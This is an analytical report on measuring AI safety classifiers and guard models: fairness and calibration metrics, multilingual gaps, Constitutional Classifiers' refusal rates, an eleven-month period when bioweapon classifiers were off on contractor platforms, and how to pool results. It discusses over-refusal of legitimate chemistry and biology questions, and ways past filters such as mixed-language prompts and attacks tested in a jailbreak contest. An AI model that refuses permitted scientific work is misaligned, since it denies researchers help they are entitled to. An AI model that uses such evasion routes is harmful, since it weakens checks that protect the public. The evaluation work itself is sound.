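Suppose four messages mention a religion and four don't. Among those that do, the two harmful messages score 0.95 and 0.85, and the two harmless ones score 0.70 and 0.50. Among those that don't, the harmful messages score 0.80 and 0.60, and the harmless ones score 0.30 and 0.10. The classifier ranks the messages perfectly within each group, and the overall AUROC is 0.94. But the BPSN is only 0.75, because a harmless message that mentions a religion scores 0.70, higher than a harmful message that doesn't, at 0.60. No single threshold can sort all eight messages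 correctly, although a separate threshold for each group could.

### Guard models in many languages

A guard trained mainly on English may miss harmful text in other languages. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight existing moderation systems with its own guards, trained on 17 languages. One test was MultiJail, a set of mostly harmful prompts in English and in translation. The F1 of MD-Judge, an older guard, fell from 91 in English to 38 in the other languages. Since nearly all the prompts are harmful, an F1 of 38 implies that it caught only about a quarter of them. Llama Guard 3 fell only from 80 to 78, and the best PolyGuard model fell from 94 to 86.

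Results on toxic text from real users were worse. Llama Guard 3 caught 10% of the toxic messages in a Ukrainian collection and 12% in a collection of Thai tweets, compared with 40% in an English one. The best PolyGuard model caught 65% of the Ukrainian messages, 46% of the Thai and 85% of the English. These collections differ in content as well as language, so the gaps may not be due to language alone. The comparison used only toxic messages, so it doesn't measure false-alarm rates.

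*HaloGuard 1.0* reports both false positives and false negatives on Kumar and colleagues' benchmark, which contains the same English prompts translated into 16 languages. The developer produced these figures itself, for a small and a larger version of its guard.

| Language of the prompts | Small version: false alarms / misses | Larger version: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% / 0.3% | 16.1% / 0.3% |
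| Ten other European languages | 16.2% / 1.0% | 12.7% / 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% / 1.4% | 17.6% / 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% / 2.0% | 17.8% / 2.6% |
| Hindi | 68.5% / 5.8% | 60.7% / 9.3% |
| Thai | 62.7% / 8.7% | 52.6% / 12.0% |

(The paper labels the last two rows "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but the benchmark contains only one language from each of those groups.)

The paper compares these false-alarm rates with an English rate of 4.3% from different test sets, which makes every other language look bad. On the same prompts, the English rate is 22.1%, and only Hindi and Thai are much worse. Both also have more misses than English, so changing the threshold cannot bring them up to the English result. Raising it would reduce false alarms but add more misses.

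It is less clear why the guard does so badly in Hindi and Thai. An early version was trained on translations of only the harmful prompts, and it treated any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It gave the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" a score close to 1. The developers then added harmless translations. They attribute the remaining errors to a shortage of harmful training examples in the Indic and Southeast Asian languages, but their own figures do not support this. Harmful prompts make up 29% and 30% of the training data in those two groups, but only 25% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard does about as well as in English.

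The benchmark covers no African languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards in ten of them, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu, with about 1,000 prompts per language. About half the prompts were harmful. Nearly half of the guards had a weighted F1 (an average over the safe and unsafe classes) of 53% or less, when random guessing would give about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while other guards tended to flag harmless ones. The models best at recognising harmful prompts often had the largest gaps between English and the African languages.

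Sabadin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual guards, in 11 languages. (Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, whose service Tuzhykov audited, but they did not test any commercial product.) The test cases paired harmful messages with harmless ones that look similar. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than an individual native speaker on the same cases. The more capable systems ranked messages better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

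The gap between the best- and worst-served languages therefore grew with capability, even though no language had to get worse for that to happen. A small gap isn't necessarily good either. In *SEALGuard* (2025), a small version of Llama Guard caught only 45% of harmful prompts in English and the same share in Southeast Asian languages. False alarm rates can mislead in the same way if they are the only error reported, because a guard that flags almost nothing in a language has very few false alarms there and may appear to treat its speakers most fairly.

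Sampling error also widens the gap between the best and worst results, as it did for the ten models' responses in the previous section. If 11 languages all had a true false-alarm rate of 10%, testing 100 harmless messages in each would typically produce a gap of nine or ten percentage points between the highest and lowest measured rates.

Training on the languages concerned seems to help. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that a guard trained on Indic-language data had a mean F1 of 0.88 over 11 languages, with little variation between them. The paper also calls the guard's threshold "calibrated", but only because the guard's average F1 is nearly the same for prompts and responses, a comparison that does not involve predicted probabilities. Evidence on calibration by language is scarce, so a site that uses one probability cut-off for several languages would have to check calibration in each language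 with its own labels.

### Translated and native test items

Translating one set of prompts keeps the subject matter constant, so differences in performance are easier to attribute to language, but a translation error can change whether an item is harmful. Kumar and colleagues had people check 50 items in each of 16 languages. The checkers rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average, and their majority verdict on whether an item was harmful almost never changed after translation. This is reassuring for those languages, most of which have plenty of text for translation models to learn from.

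Translations into less common languages are harder to check. The developers of HaloGuard used a language model to check whether Amharic translations had kept their harmful intent. The model rejected 29 of 30, although a manual review found all of them accurate. Bad translations can also distort test results. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) traced some of the most extreme results on MultiJail to severe mistranslations. That study measured whether chatbots gave in to harmful prompts, not whether classifiers flagged them. In 22 of its 61 model configurations, English was the weaker language.

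Even a perfect translation covers only the harms that the original writers thought of. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that assumes all Indonesians are Muslim, which leading guards let through. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) addresses this with 13,830 prompts that native speakers approved, many of them about local customs and taboos. Guards that did well in English did worse on these prompts, partly because they missed more of the harmful ones. On cultural items from this benchmark, ShieldGemma's area under the precision-recall curve was 75% for prompts but only 55% for responses. Tasawong and colleagues' largest guard, trained on synthetic text about the region, reached 80% for prompts and 75% for responses, and its results differed by less than one point between languages.

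The AfriGuard prompts are between translated and native text. A language model wrote local scenarios and prompts in English. Native speakers judged the scenarios and labelled the prompts, and annotators corrected machine translations of the prompts. The topics are local, but the wording may still be closer to English than a Wolof speaker's own wording would be.

### Mixed-language text

Many people mix two languages in one message. Kumar and colleagues scored 11 systems on one set of prompts in English, in translation and in mixed-language form. For ten of them, the mixed version was harder than English but easier than the full translation, perhaps because it kept some English words. On a different set, written to attack chatbots, MD-Judge's F1 fell from 91 in English to 50 on the mixed version, the best PolyGuard model's fell from about 95 to 90, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 80.

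*Going PLACES* (2026) took mixed-language prompts that people had written for image generators, translated the foreign parts into English, and compared how two filters treated each version. With one filter, 2.1% of all prompts passed in mixed form but were flagged in English. The share is larger among only the prompts flagged in English. If the filter flagged 10% of the English versions, for example, mixing languages would have let about a fifth of those prompts through.

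### A representative day on Twitter

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used random samples of all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, whereas all the tests above use items that someone selected or wrote. It sampled 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three annotators labelled every tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

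The researchers tested public hate-speech detectors, two general-purpose language models and Perspective, a widely used toxicity-detection service from Google. They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averaged 87% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9% on the random tweets.

Much of the drop from 87% to 9% could come from lower prevalence alone, just as Tuteliq's precision would fall from 96% to about 18% at a prevalence of 1%. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the detectors' error rates were worse on real tweets.

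To give a better idea of the error rates, a separate analysis by Tonneau and colleagues can be used, in which they calculated what share of hateful tweets moderators would find if they reviewed only the highest-scoring tweets. Because hate was rare, reviewing 1% of tweets corresponds to a false-alarm rate of just under 1%. For most languages and countries, the best detector still missed 60% to 80% of the hateful tweets at that level. Reviewing 10% of tweets reduced the misses to between 10% and 30% in most samples, but the detector still missed 60% in Turkish.

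Average precision was higher for the five European languages (23%) than for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish (9%), but English was at 10%, slightly below Indonesian. It also varied between countries that share a language, from 43% in India and 31% in Nigeria to 12% in the United States and 9% in Kenya. The higher prevalence of hateful tweets in India partly explains its higher score, but prevalence cannot explain Nigeria's result, since only 0.3% of Nigerian tweets were hateful. The best detector in Nigeria was trained using a definition of hate close to the one that Tonneau and colleagues used. These figures are imprecise because the samples contained few hateful tweets. The Kenyan sample had just 31, and no sample had more than 430.

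The amount of training data did not seem to explain the differences. Detectors did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets were closer to those in the real tweets (a correlation of 0.76 over the 12 samples). Political groups, for instance, were the target of 66% of hateful German tweets but receive little attention in research datasets. Offensive tweets that were not hateful caused many of the false alarms and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Tonneau and colleagues did not measure calibration, and the detectors date from 2024 or earlier.

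### Equal treatment has several meanings

A company that finds such gaps may want to treat all groups equally. It could aim for equal false-alarm rates, so that harmless users run the same risk of being flagged, or equal miss rates, so that everyone gets the same protection. It could also aim for flags that are equally likely to be right, so that a moderator can trust them equally in every language. An imperfect classifier cannot achieve all three if the prevalence of harmful content differs between groups.

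The formula for positive predictive value (PPV, the share of flags that are right) in the first section shows why. Solving it for the false-alarm rate *f*, with miss rate *m* and prevalence *p*, gives

*f* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − *m*).

If PPV and the miss rate are the same in two groups, each group's false-alarm rate must be proportional to the odds that a message from that group is harmful. Suppose each group sends 10,000 messages, and in both groups 80% of flags are right and 20% of harmful messages go unflagged.

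| Prevalence | Harmful messages | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 2.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.2% |

A harmless message from the first group is 11 times as likely to be flagged as one from the second (2.2% compared with 0.2%). The company could raise the second group's false-alarm rate to 2.2%, but then only 27% of the flags in that group would be correct. It could instead lower the first group's rate to 0.2% while keeping 80% of that group's flags correct, but it would catch only 7% of the group's harmful messages.

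Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017 in a study of scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores, which does not depend on a threshold. If scores are calibrated in a group, their average equals the group's prevalence. Writing *s*₁ for the average score of harmful items and *s*₀ for that of harmless ones,

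*p* × *s*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *s*₀ = *p*, so *s*₀/(1 − *s*₁) = *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the same in two groups, the left side of the second equation is the same too, so the prevalences must be equal. The only exception is a perfect classifier, for which *s*₀ is 0 and *s*₁ is 1.

Mathematics alone can't settle whether a company should equalize false-alarm rates or miss rates across groups. The false-alarm rate matters most to harmless users when a flag closes an account. If a flag only sends a message to a reviewer, equal miss rates may matter more, because the main risk is that threats against one group go unnoticed.

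The prevalences themselves may also be wrong. If annotators mistake a dialect for abuse, as Sap and colleagues found, the recorded prevalence of harm among its speakers will be too high. Suppose that 1% of a group's messages are harmful and annotators wrongly label another 3% as harmful. The recorded prevalence is then 4%, and a classifier that copies the annotators appears to make no false alarms, even though three-quarters of its flags are wrong. A company that accepted a higher false-alarm rate for this group because of its higher recorded prevalence would add to the annotators' error.

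### Calibration in many groups at once

A classifier calibrated for each language can still be miscalibrated for groups within or across languages. A score of 0.2 might be right for Hausa messages on average but too high for doctors who write in Hausa. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposes a stricter requirement called multicalibration. The average score must lie within a small tolerance of the observed frequency of harm at every level of the score, for every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so one message can count as Hausa, medical and written by a new user.

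The algorithm divides the existing scores into bands. It then looks for any combination of group and band where the average score differs from the frequency of harm by more than the tolerance. For example, if 35% of the Hausa messages with scores near 0.2 are harmful, it adds 0.15 to the scores of all those messages. This may make the scores of some medical messages too high, in which case a later step lowers them. The algorithm repeats the search until every combination is within the tolerance.

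The process must end, because each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of messages corrected times the square of the gap. If every correction covers at least 1% of messages and closes a gap of at least five percentage points, the score falls by at least 0.000025 each time. The score always lies between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 40,000 corrections. The 2017 paper shows that the resulting predictor need not be much more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

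The method needs many labels. Estimating a frequency near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 labelled messages, so the 200 combinations of 20 languages and ten score bands could require up to 77,000. Groups may overlap, so each label counts towards both the message's language and its author's profession. Calibrating every pairing of 20 languages and ten professions separately could take ten times as many labels. Testers also need fresh data for a final check, because thousands of corrections based on one sample can fit its noise. Where harm is rare, small groups have far too few harmful messages for this method, just as small sites have too few to measure recall.

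Multicalibration also doesn't make error rates equal, and the formula above shows that it usually can't. Nor does it improve ranking where the scores contain no information. If a guard ranks Arabic messages no better than chance, and 1% of them are harmful, the algorithm could give every Arabic message a score of 0.01. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with any ordinary threshold the guard would flag nothing in Arabic.

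### When nobody knows who belongs to a group

All of these methods require the tester to know which group each message belongs to. Services seldom record a user's dialect or ethnicity, and asking for it creates a privacy risk, so researchers often infer the group. Tonneau and colleagues estimated each user's country from the location in their profile, which people can leave blank or make up. Even the language of a message is uncertain when the message is short or mixes languages.

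Randomly assigning some messages to the wrong group makes gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose the true false-alarm rates are 20% in one group and 10% in another, and a fifth of the messages assigned to each group belong to the other. The tester would measure 18% and 12%, a gap of six points instead of ten. Errors that aren't random have less predictable effects. A program that recognises a dialect from its spelling and grammar finds the messages with the most dialect features, and if those features also set off the classifier, the measured false-alarm rate will be higher than the group's true rate. The program would also assign dialect speakers who write in standard English to the comparison group. A tester can ask a sample of users which language or dialect they use and compare their answers with the inferred groups, though the people who agree to answer may differ from those who don't.

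## What is known about classifiers for biological, chemical and cyber misuse?

Services also seldom record their users' professions, which may matter more than language for a dangerous-capability classifier. Most people never ask a chatbot about toxins or software vulnerabilities, but a toxicologist or a security tester may do so all day. Anthropic has published several alarm rates for such classifiers, most of them averages over all users. Miss rates are harder to establish, because attempts to build a weapon are rare and developers can't publish realistic test questions.

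### Alarm rates for Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives alarm rates for three versions from 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues give one for the system they described in January 2026.

| Version | Constitution | Sample | Refusals |
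|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude.ai traffic, size and dates not stated | about 44% |
| Improved version | same as the prototype | Claude.ai traffic, size and dates not stated | about 1.74% |
| Chemical version | chemical weapons only | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations from Free and Pro users | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
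| January 2026 system | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 | 0.05% |

The rows measure different things, so the almost thousandfold drop from 44% to 0.05% doesn't all reflect better classifiers. Anthropic built the prototype for a contest in which outsiders tried to defeat it, and chose thresholds that would stop attacks even if that meant many false alarms. The chemical version uses the same methods as the improved version but covers only one kind of weapon, so its lower rate partly reflects a narrower task.

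The 0.38 percentage points correspond to 19 of the 5,000 conversations (95% interval 0.23 to 0.59). The sample also left out companies that connect their own software to Claude, such as a drug maker with a research assistant for its chemists.

The two figures also use different units. The 0.38 points refer to conversations and the 0.05% to queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. If every query had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, a conversation of ten queries would have about a 0.5% chance of at least one refusal. Refusals probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the true figure lower, but the two rates still can't be compared directly.

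When Anthropic announced the new system, it compared its refusal rate of 0.05% with the older system's 0.38% and reported an 87% drop. Cunningham and colleagues also give a refusal rate of 0.073% for the older design with the broad constitution and a threshold that flags 0.1% of WildChat. If that rate comes from comparable traffic, the drop is 32%. Two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's main advantages over them are that it needs less computation and resists attacks better.

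The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without acting on it. This is a good way to measure the alarm rate, because users see no refusals and so have no reason to reword their questions. The figure covers one model in one month.

### Refusals and false alarms

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system would refuse, which includes correct refusals. Anthropic's announcement calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-alarm rate.

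Suppose that one query in 10,000 is harmful and the system catches 95% of harmful queries. Of the 0.05% of queries that the system refuses, correct refusals then account for 0.0095 percentage points, so the false-alarm rate is about 0.04%. If one query in 1,900 were harmful, with the same catch rate, all the refusals could be correct and the false-alarm rate could be zero. The false-alarm rate on this traffic is therefore at most about 0.05%, and someone would have to label the refused queries to find out how much lower it is.

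CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes Anthropic as saying that newer models such as Claude Fable 5 restrict "a wide range of dual-use biological research queries". Dual-use research is work that could serve both medicine and weapons. Under such a policy, refusing a vaccine researcher's question can be correct, so it would not count as a false alarm. A classifier could therefore have a false-alarm rate near zero and still block biologists' questions every day. The refusal rate among biologists would show how much the policy hinders them, however the developer labels the refusals.

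The policy change also means that the 0.05% figure does not apply to Fable 5. According to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*, Anthropic aimed its safeguards for 2025 models such as Sonnet 4.5 mostly at novices trying to recreate known biological weapons. A classifier that also restricts advanced research will refuse more requests from professional scientists.

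### Results on chemistry questions

*Constitutional Classifiers* tested the chemical version on three collections of chemistry text: school and college exam questions from MMLU, questions from GPQA that are difficult even for people with advanced training, and 1,000 queries from WildChat.

| Text | Blocked by the chemical version |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points beyond the model's own refusals |
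| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| WildChat queries about chemistry | 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

The rate on GPQA is almost 70 times the rate on random conversations. Exam questions contain no requests for weapons, so practically all of these are false alarms. The 26% rate suggests that false alarms may be a problem in advanced chemistry generally, but it is a poor estimate for any particular laboratory because few chemists use chatbots mainly to solve exam problems.

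The WildChat queries come from real users, and Anthropic used a language model to pick out conversations about chemistry. The paper calls them benign, but the selection step checked only their topic, so some of the 34 blocked queries may have been blocked correctly. Anthropic also used WildChat to set the thresholds, with a limit of 5% on false alarms for single questions and 0.5 extra percentage points for longer conversations. The 3.4% figure is therefore not a fully external result, and the rate could be higher for real chemists.

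The paper attributes the GPQA result to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. Larger classifiers that caught the same share of attacks raised fewer false alarms on both sets of exam questions. If this explanation is right, false alarms should become less common as the underlying models improve. Better models would not reduce refusals of questions that the constitution itself forbids, because a classifier that understands those questions better will refuse them more reliably.

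The first stage of the later system is the probe on the model's internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two separate language-model classifiers to flag the same share of ordinary chat (0.1% of WildChat), and found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other two. In the final system, the probe contributes 55% of the score that the second stage uses to make its decision.

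### What an average can hide

A simple calculation shows how badly a small group can fare behind a low average. Suppose a group sends a share *s* of all queries and has a refusal rate *r*, and everyone else has a refusal rate *q*. The overall rate is

*R* = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *q*.

Since *q* cannot be negative, *s* × *r* cannot be larger than *R*, and so

*r* ≤ *R*/*s*.

The table applies this limit to ten million queries with an overall refusal rate of 0.05%, or 5,000 refusals.

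| Group's share of traffic | Group's queries | Highest possible refusal rate in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 100% |

If virologists sent one query in a thousand, the system could refuse half of their queries and still have an overall refusal rate of 0.05%. That would require it to refuse no one else, which is unlikely. But if it refused 0.04% of everyone else's queries and the overall rate stayed the same, the virologists' refusal rate would still be about 10%.

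Rearranging the formula gives the largest share of traffic that a group with a known block rate could make up. For the chemical version, the overall increase was 0.38 percentage points. Given that increase, conversations blocked as often as GPQA questions (26.05%) could make up at most 1.5% of Claude.ai traffic, and conversations blocked as often as the WildChat chemistry queries could make up at most 11%.

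A random sample of all traffic does little to narrow these ranges. A sample of 5,000 conversations would contain about five from a group that makes up 0.1% of the traffic. If the classifier let all five through, the 95% interval for the group's refusal rate would still reach 52%. The tester needs to sample within the group, for example by using a topic classifier to find conversations about virology. This selects conversations by subject rather than by the user's profession, so the sample would also include students and novelists.

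Researchers' complaints that a model refused their legitimate work show that false alarms occur and which subjects cause them. They can't replace such a sample because they don't show how often this happens. Researchers who complain rarely count the similar requests that went through, and those who had no trouble have no reason to write. A hundred complaints could come from a classifier that refuses 1% of biologists' questions or one that refuses 30%.

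A relative improvement leaves the absolute rate unknown. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's revised classifier rerouted 85% fewer biology requests, which could be a fall from 40% of biologists' requests to 6%, or equally from 4% to 0.6%. A biologist would still run into the classifier several times a week in the first case, but hardly ever in the second.

### Topic filters

OpenAI describes a different division of work between two classifiers in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote. A fast first classifier decides only whether content is related to biology, and a second, which needs more compute, examines the content that the first passes on. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability to GPT-5's reasoning model. The company did this as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice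 cause severe biological harm.

A topic filter is relatively easy to validate. Its reference label is "about biology", so testers can use an unlimited supply of harmless questions, and anyone with a biology degree can check the labels. Only the second classifier needs dangerous examples. But high recall for the filter does not ensure high recall for the whole system, because the system's recall is the product of the two. If the filter passes on 98% of dangerous biology exchanges and the second classifier catches 90% of those, the system catches 88%. The 90% must also be measured on exchanges that the filter passed on, because a second classifier that does well on a separate set of obvious requests may do worse on these.

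Such a filter also makes it easy to calculate a refusal rate for its subject. The system can refuse only exchanges that the filter passes on, so *R*/*s* is the actual refusal rate among those exchanges rather than an upper limit. If the filter passes on 2% of traffic and the system refuses 0.02% of all traffic, it refuses 1% of the exchanges that the filter classifies as biology. A company could publish *R* and *s* without revealing any test questions.

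The calculation is less useful for Anthropic's system, although the numbers are public. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, and the system refused 0.05%, so about one in 110 of the exchanges passed on ended in refusal. But the probe screens for signs of misuse, not for a subject, so the 5.5% could contain most of the virology on the service or very little of it.

The GPT-5 card also includes results on forbidden content, for which another language model judged GPT-5's own answers. These results measure how often GPT-5 writes something it shouldn't, and a separate classifier could make quite different errors. If the model itself refuses the easy cases, the classifier is useful mainly for the difficult ones, and a test set full of easy cases will overstate how much it adds.

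### Traffic that the classifiers never read

All these rates describe places where the classifiers were running. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) describes Anthropic's August disclosure, in its *Risk Report* (2026), that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where paid contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the model, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had hired and vetted them, and many of those companies lacked checks that would have stopped even a low-level attacker.

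The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges, so reviewers received no alerts. A dashboard of alarms would not have revealed the problem, because a site with no classifier and a site with no harmful traffic both produce zero alarms.

The eleven months include December 2025, when Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate. That figure may be perfectly accurate for the traffic it covers. On the contractor platforms, however, the classifiers had a miss rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero. If *m* is the miss rate where the classifiers run and *c* is the share of all harmful exchanges that take place where they don't,

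overall miss rate = *m*(1 − *c*) + *c*.

If a classifier misses 5% of harmful exchanges on the platforms it covers, and a tenth of all harmful exchanges occur on platforms it does not cover, the overall miss rate would be 14.5%. Improving the classifier could not bring that rate below 10%. The overall rate depends on the uncovered platforms' share of harmful exchanges, which can be much larger than their share of traffic if attackers learn that those platforms are unprotected.

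Anthropic later had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent on these platforms. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers, and 62 came from other sources. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a manual review of the 62 and of 30 red-team transcripts found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly worrying misuse.

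This is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the other exchanges. The review has verification bias because only flagged transcripts were checked. As Constantin describes it, the model screened what people wrote and not Claude's answers, so it could have missed a harmless-looking question that got a dangerous answer. Red-teaming accounts for 378 of the flagged transcripts. If Anthropic knows how many red-team transcripts on biological weapons the platforms held in total, it can calculate what share Sonnet 5 found and use that to estimate how much the review missed. The estimate would probably be optimistic, because real attackers might be more careful than paid testers.

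Clubic reports that Anthropic now considers it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere, and that it raised its estimate of chemical and biological weapons risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible". Nobody outside the company has confirmed the findings through a formal review of the report. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one but has not done so.

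For cyber misuse, some differences in classifier coverage are deliberate. Companies that test a model's hacking ability before release need a version that doesn't refuse, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. After incidents in such outside environments, Anthropic asked all of these organisations to commit to best practices. The models it releases generally do have classifiers, so a miss rate measured on a released model doesn't apply to these test sites, where other controls have to prevent misuse. The alarm rates for Constitutional Classifiers don't apply to hacking either, because their constitutions cover only weapons.

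### Too few true cases

A developer can measure a classifier's false alarms on as much ordinary traffic as it likes, but it has very few real attempts at mass-casualty weapons to measure misses on. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and only five of them involve work that could support biological weapons. Even if all five were true cases and a classifier had flagged every one, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would extend down to 48%. The five are also only the cases Anthropic found, so recall calculated from them would be too high.

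The five may not belong in the harmful class. The people involved were working scientists, and although Anthropic closed their accounts, CBS News quotes the company as saying that it cannot "assert that they intended harm".

Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* also mentions a figure from the same report of about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days. According to the passage that The Western Journal quotes, the search covered only activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", and most of the 35 were ordinary civilian science. Dividing 35 by a month of Claude's traffic would not give the prevalence of biological misuse, because the count includes harmless research and leaves out everyone who has no link to such an institution.

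### Labels that need experts

According to Scripps News, one of the five cases involved help with a grant application for research on how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. The work was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities in order to study them. Even a virologist who can judge the science may need to know who is asking. The Western Journal reports that a request involving research on a mosquito-borne virus had a stated civilian purpose but came from a military research facility. Some of the users had evaded regional access restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work.

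Some of the evidence against these accounts was therefore outside the text. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't use this evidence, and two identical applications could deserve different labels. Testers who label from the full investigation file will count some misses that no reader of the text could have avoided, while those who label from the text alone will leave out what the investigators knew. A useful report of a miss rate would have to state which evidence the testers used.

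Whether a prompt is harmful also depends on how detailed the answer is. The GPT-5 card argues that a choice between answering and refusing is poorly suited to biology and cybersecurity, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one would help an attacker. A test of a prompt classifier still has to label such prompts harmful or harmless. Testers who expect a detailed answer will label more of them harmful, and so record more misses, than testers who expect a general one.

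Expert time is expensive, so developers use language models for much of the grading. In the 2025 tests of Constitutional Classifiers, a model without safeguards answered each forbidden question, and other models turned its answers into a list of key points. For most of the contest, an attack counted as successful if the response scored at least half as well on this list as the unprotected model's average answer. According to the paper, this method had trouble distinguishing harmless background knowledge from usable instructions, which can cause it to count harmless responses as successes and harmful ones as failures. If the unprotected model's answers omit a crucial step, the list will too, and a response that supplies the step gets no credit for it.

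### Secret test sets

The best test of a dangerous-capability classifier would contain the questions that a weapons expert considers most useful to an attacker. Publishing them would show attackers what matters and give them material to practice on. Even the 2025 contest, with about 183 active participants, used ten questions that Anthropic considered safe to share with outsiders. The tests of the January 2026 system used eight. Outsiders can't check the assumption that a classifier that stops these questions also stops the more dangerous ones.

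A developer can use more realistic questions in a private test set, but then nobody else can examine the labels, the mix of easy and difficult items, or the overlap with the training data. All three greatly affected results on public test sets. Two companies that each report a 5% miss rate on private sets may have classifiers of very different quality, since one set may consist of direct requests and the other of requests that experts spent weeks disguising.

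Independent evaluators can keep their questions private and publish only the results. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government institutes for AI testing, and the research organisation FAR.AI, for testing versions of their system. Independent testing makes the results easier to trust, but it does not fully protect the questions, because the company can record any question sent to its service and later train on it. If the evaluator writes new questions for every round, a change in the miss rate may come from the questions rather than the classifier. Reusing the same questions allows a fair comparison over time only if the company has not learned from them.

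Running the classifier on the evaluator's own computers would avoid this, but the company would have to hand over a model that attackers would like to study. Running it locally is simple for a guard model with open weights, but would be much harder for Anthropic's system because the probe reads Claude's internal activations, so the evaluator would also need a copy of Claude.

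## How should results from several sites be pooled?

An evaluator that keeps its questions secret can still publish how many items a classifier got wrong at each site, which is enough to pool its results with those of other evaluators. Medical researchers often pool results with random-effects meta-analysis, which keeps the sites separate and estimates both the average performance and how much it varies between them. When the individual items are available, they can also be combined into one dataset and each measure calculated once, but this treats the sites as a single site and can give a very misleading answer.

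### Why stacking misleads

Suppose a classifier runs at two sites. Site A has 90 harmful and 10 harmless messages, and all of them score 0.8. Site B has 10 harmful and 90 harmless messages, and all of them score 0.2. Within each site, every harmful message ties with every harmless one, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the scores can't rank the messages. The stacked data contain 100 messages of each kind, which make 10,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message.

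| Harmful message from | Harmless message from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 900 | all tied |
| B | B | 900 | all tied |
| A | B | 8,100 | all in the right order |
| B | A | 100 | all in the wrong order |

The stacked AUROC is (8,100 + ½ × 1,800)/10,000, or 0.90. The classifier can only tell the sites apart, but its score makes it look able to recognise harm because most of the harmful messages come from site A.

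Stacking the data can also make the AUROC lower than it is at any single site. If harmful messages score 0.5 and harmless ones 0.3 at one site, and 0.9 and 0.7 at another, the AUROC is 1 at both. With equal numbers in all four groups, the stacked AUROC is only 0.75, because the harmless messages at the second site score higher than the harmful ones at the first.

Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, compared the two approaches for a model that predicts death after a head injury. Among 2,081 patients in 35 European hospitals, the AUROC was 0.80 when they pooled all patients regardless of hospital, and averaged 0.77 within hospitals. They consider the within-hospital figure more relevant, since doctors choose between patients in their own hospital.

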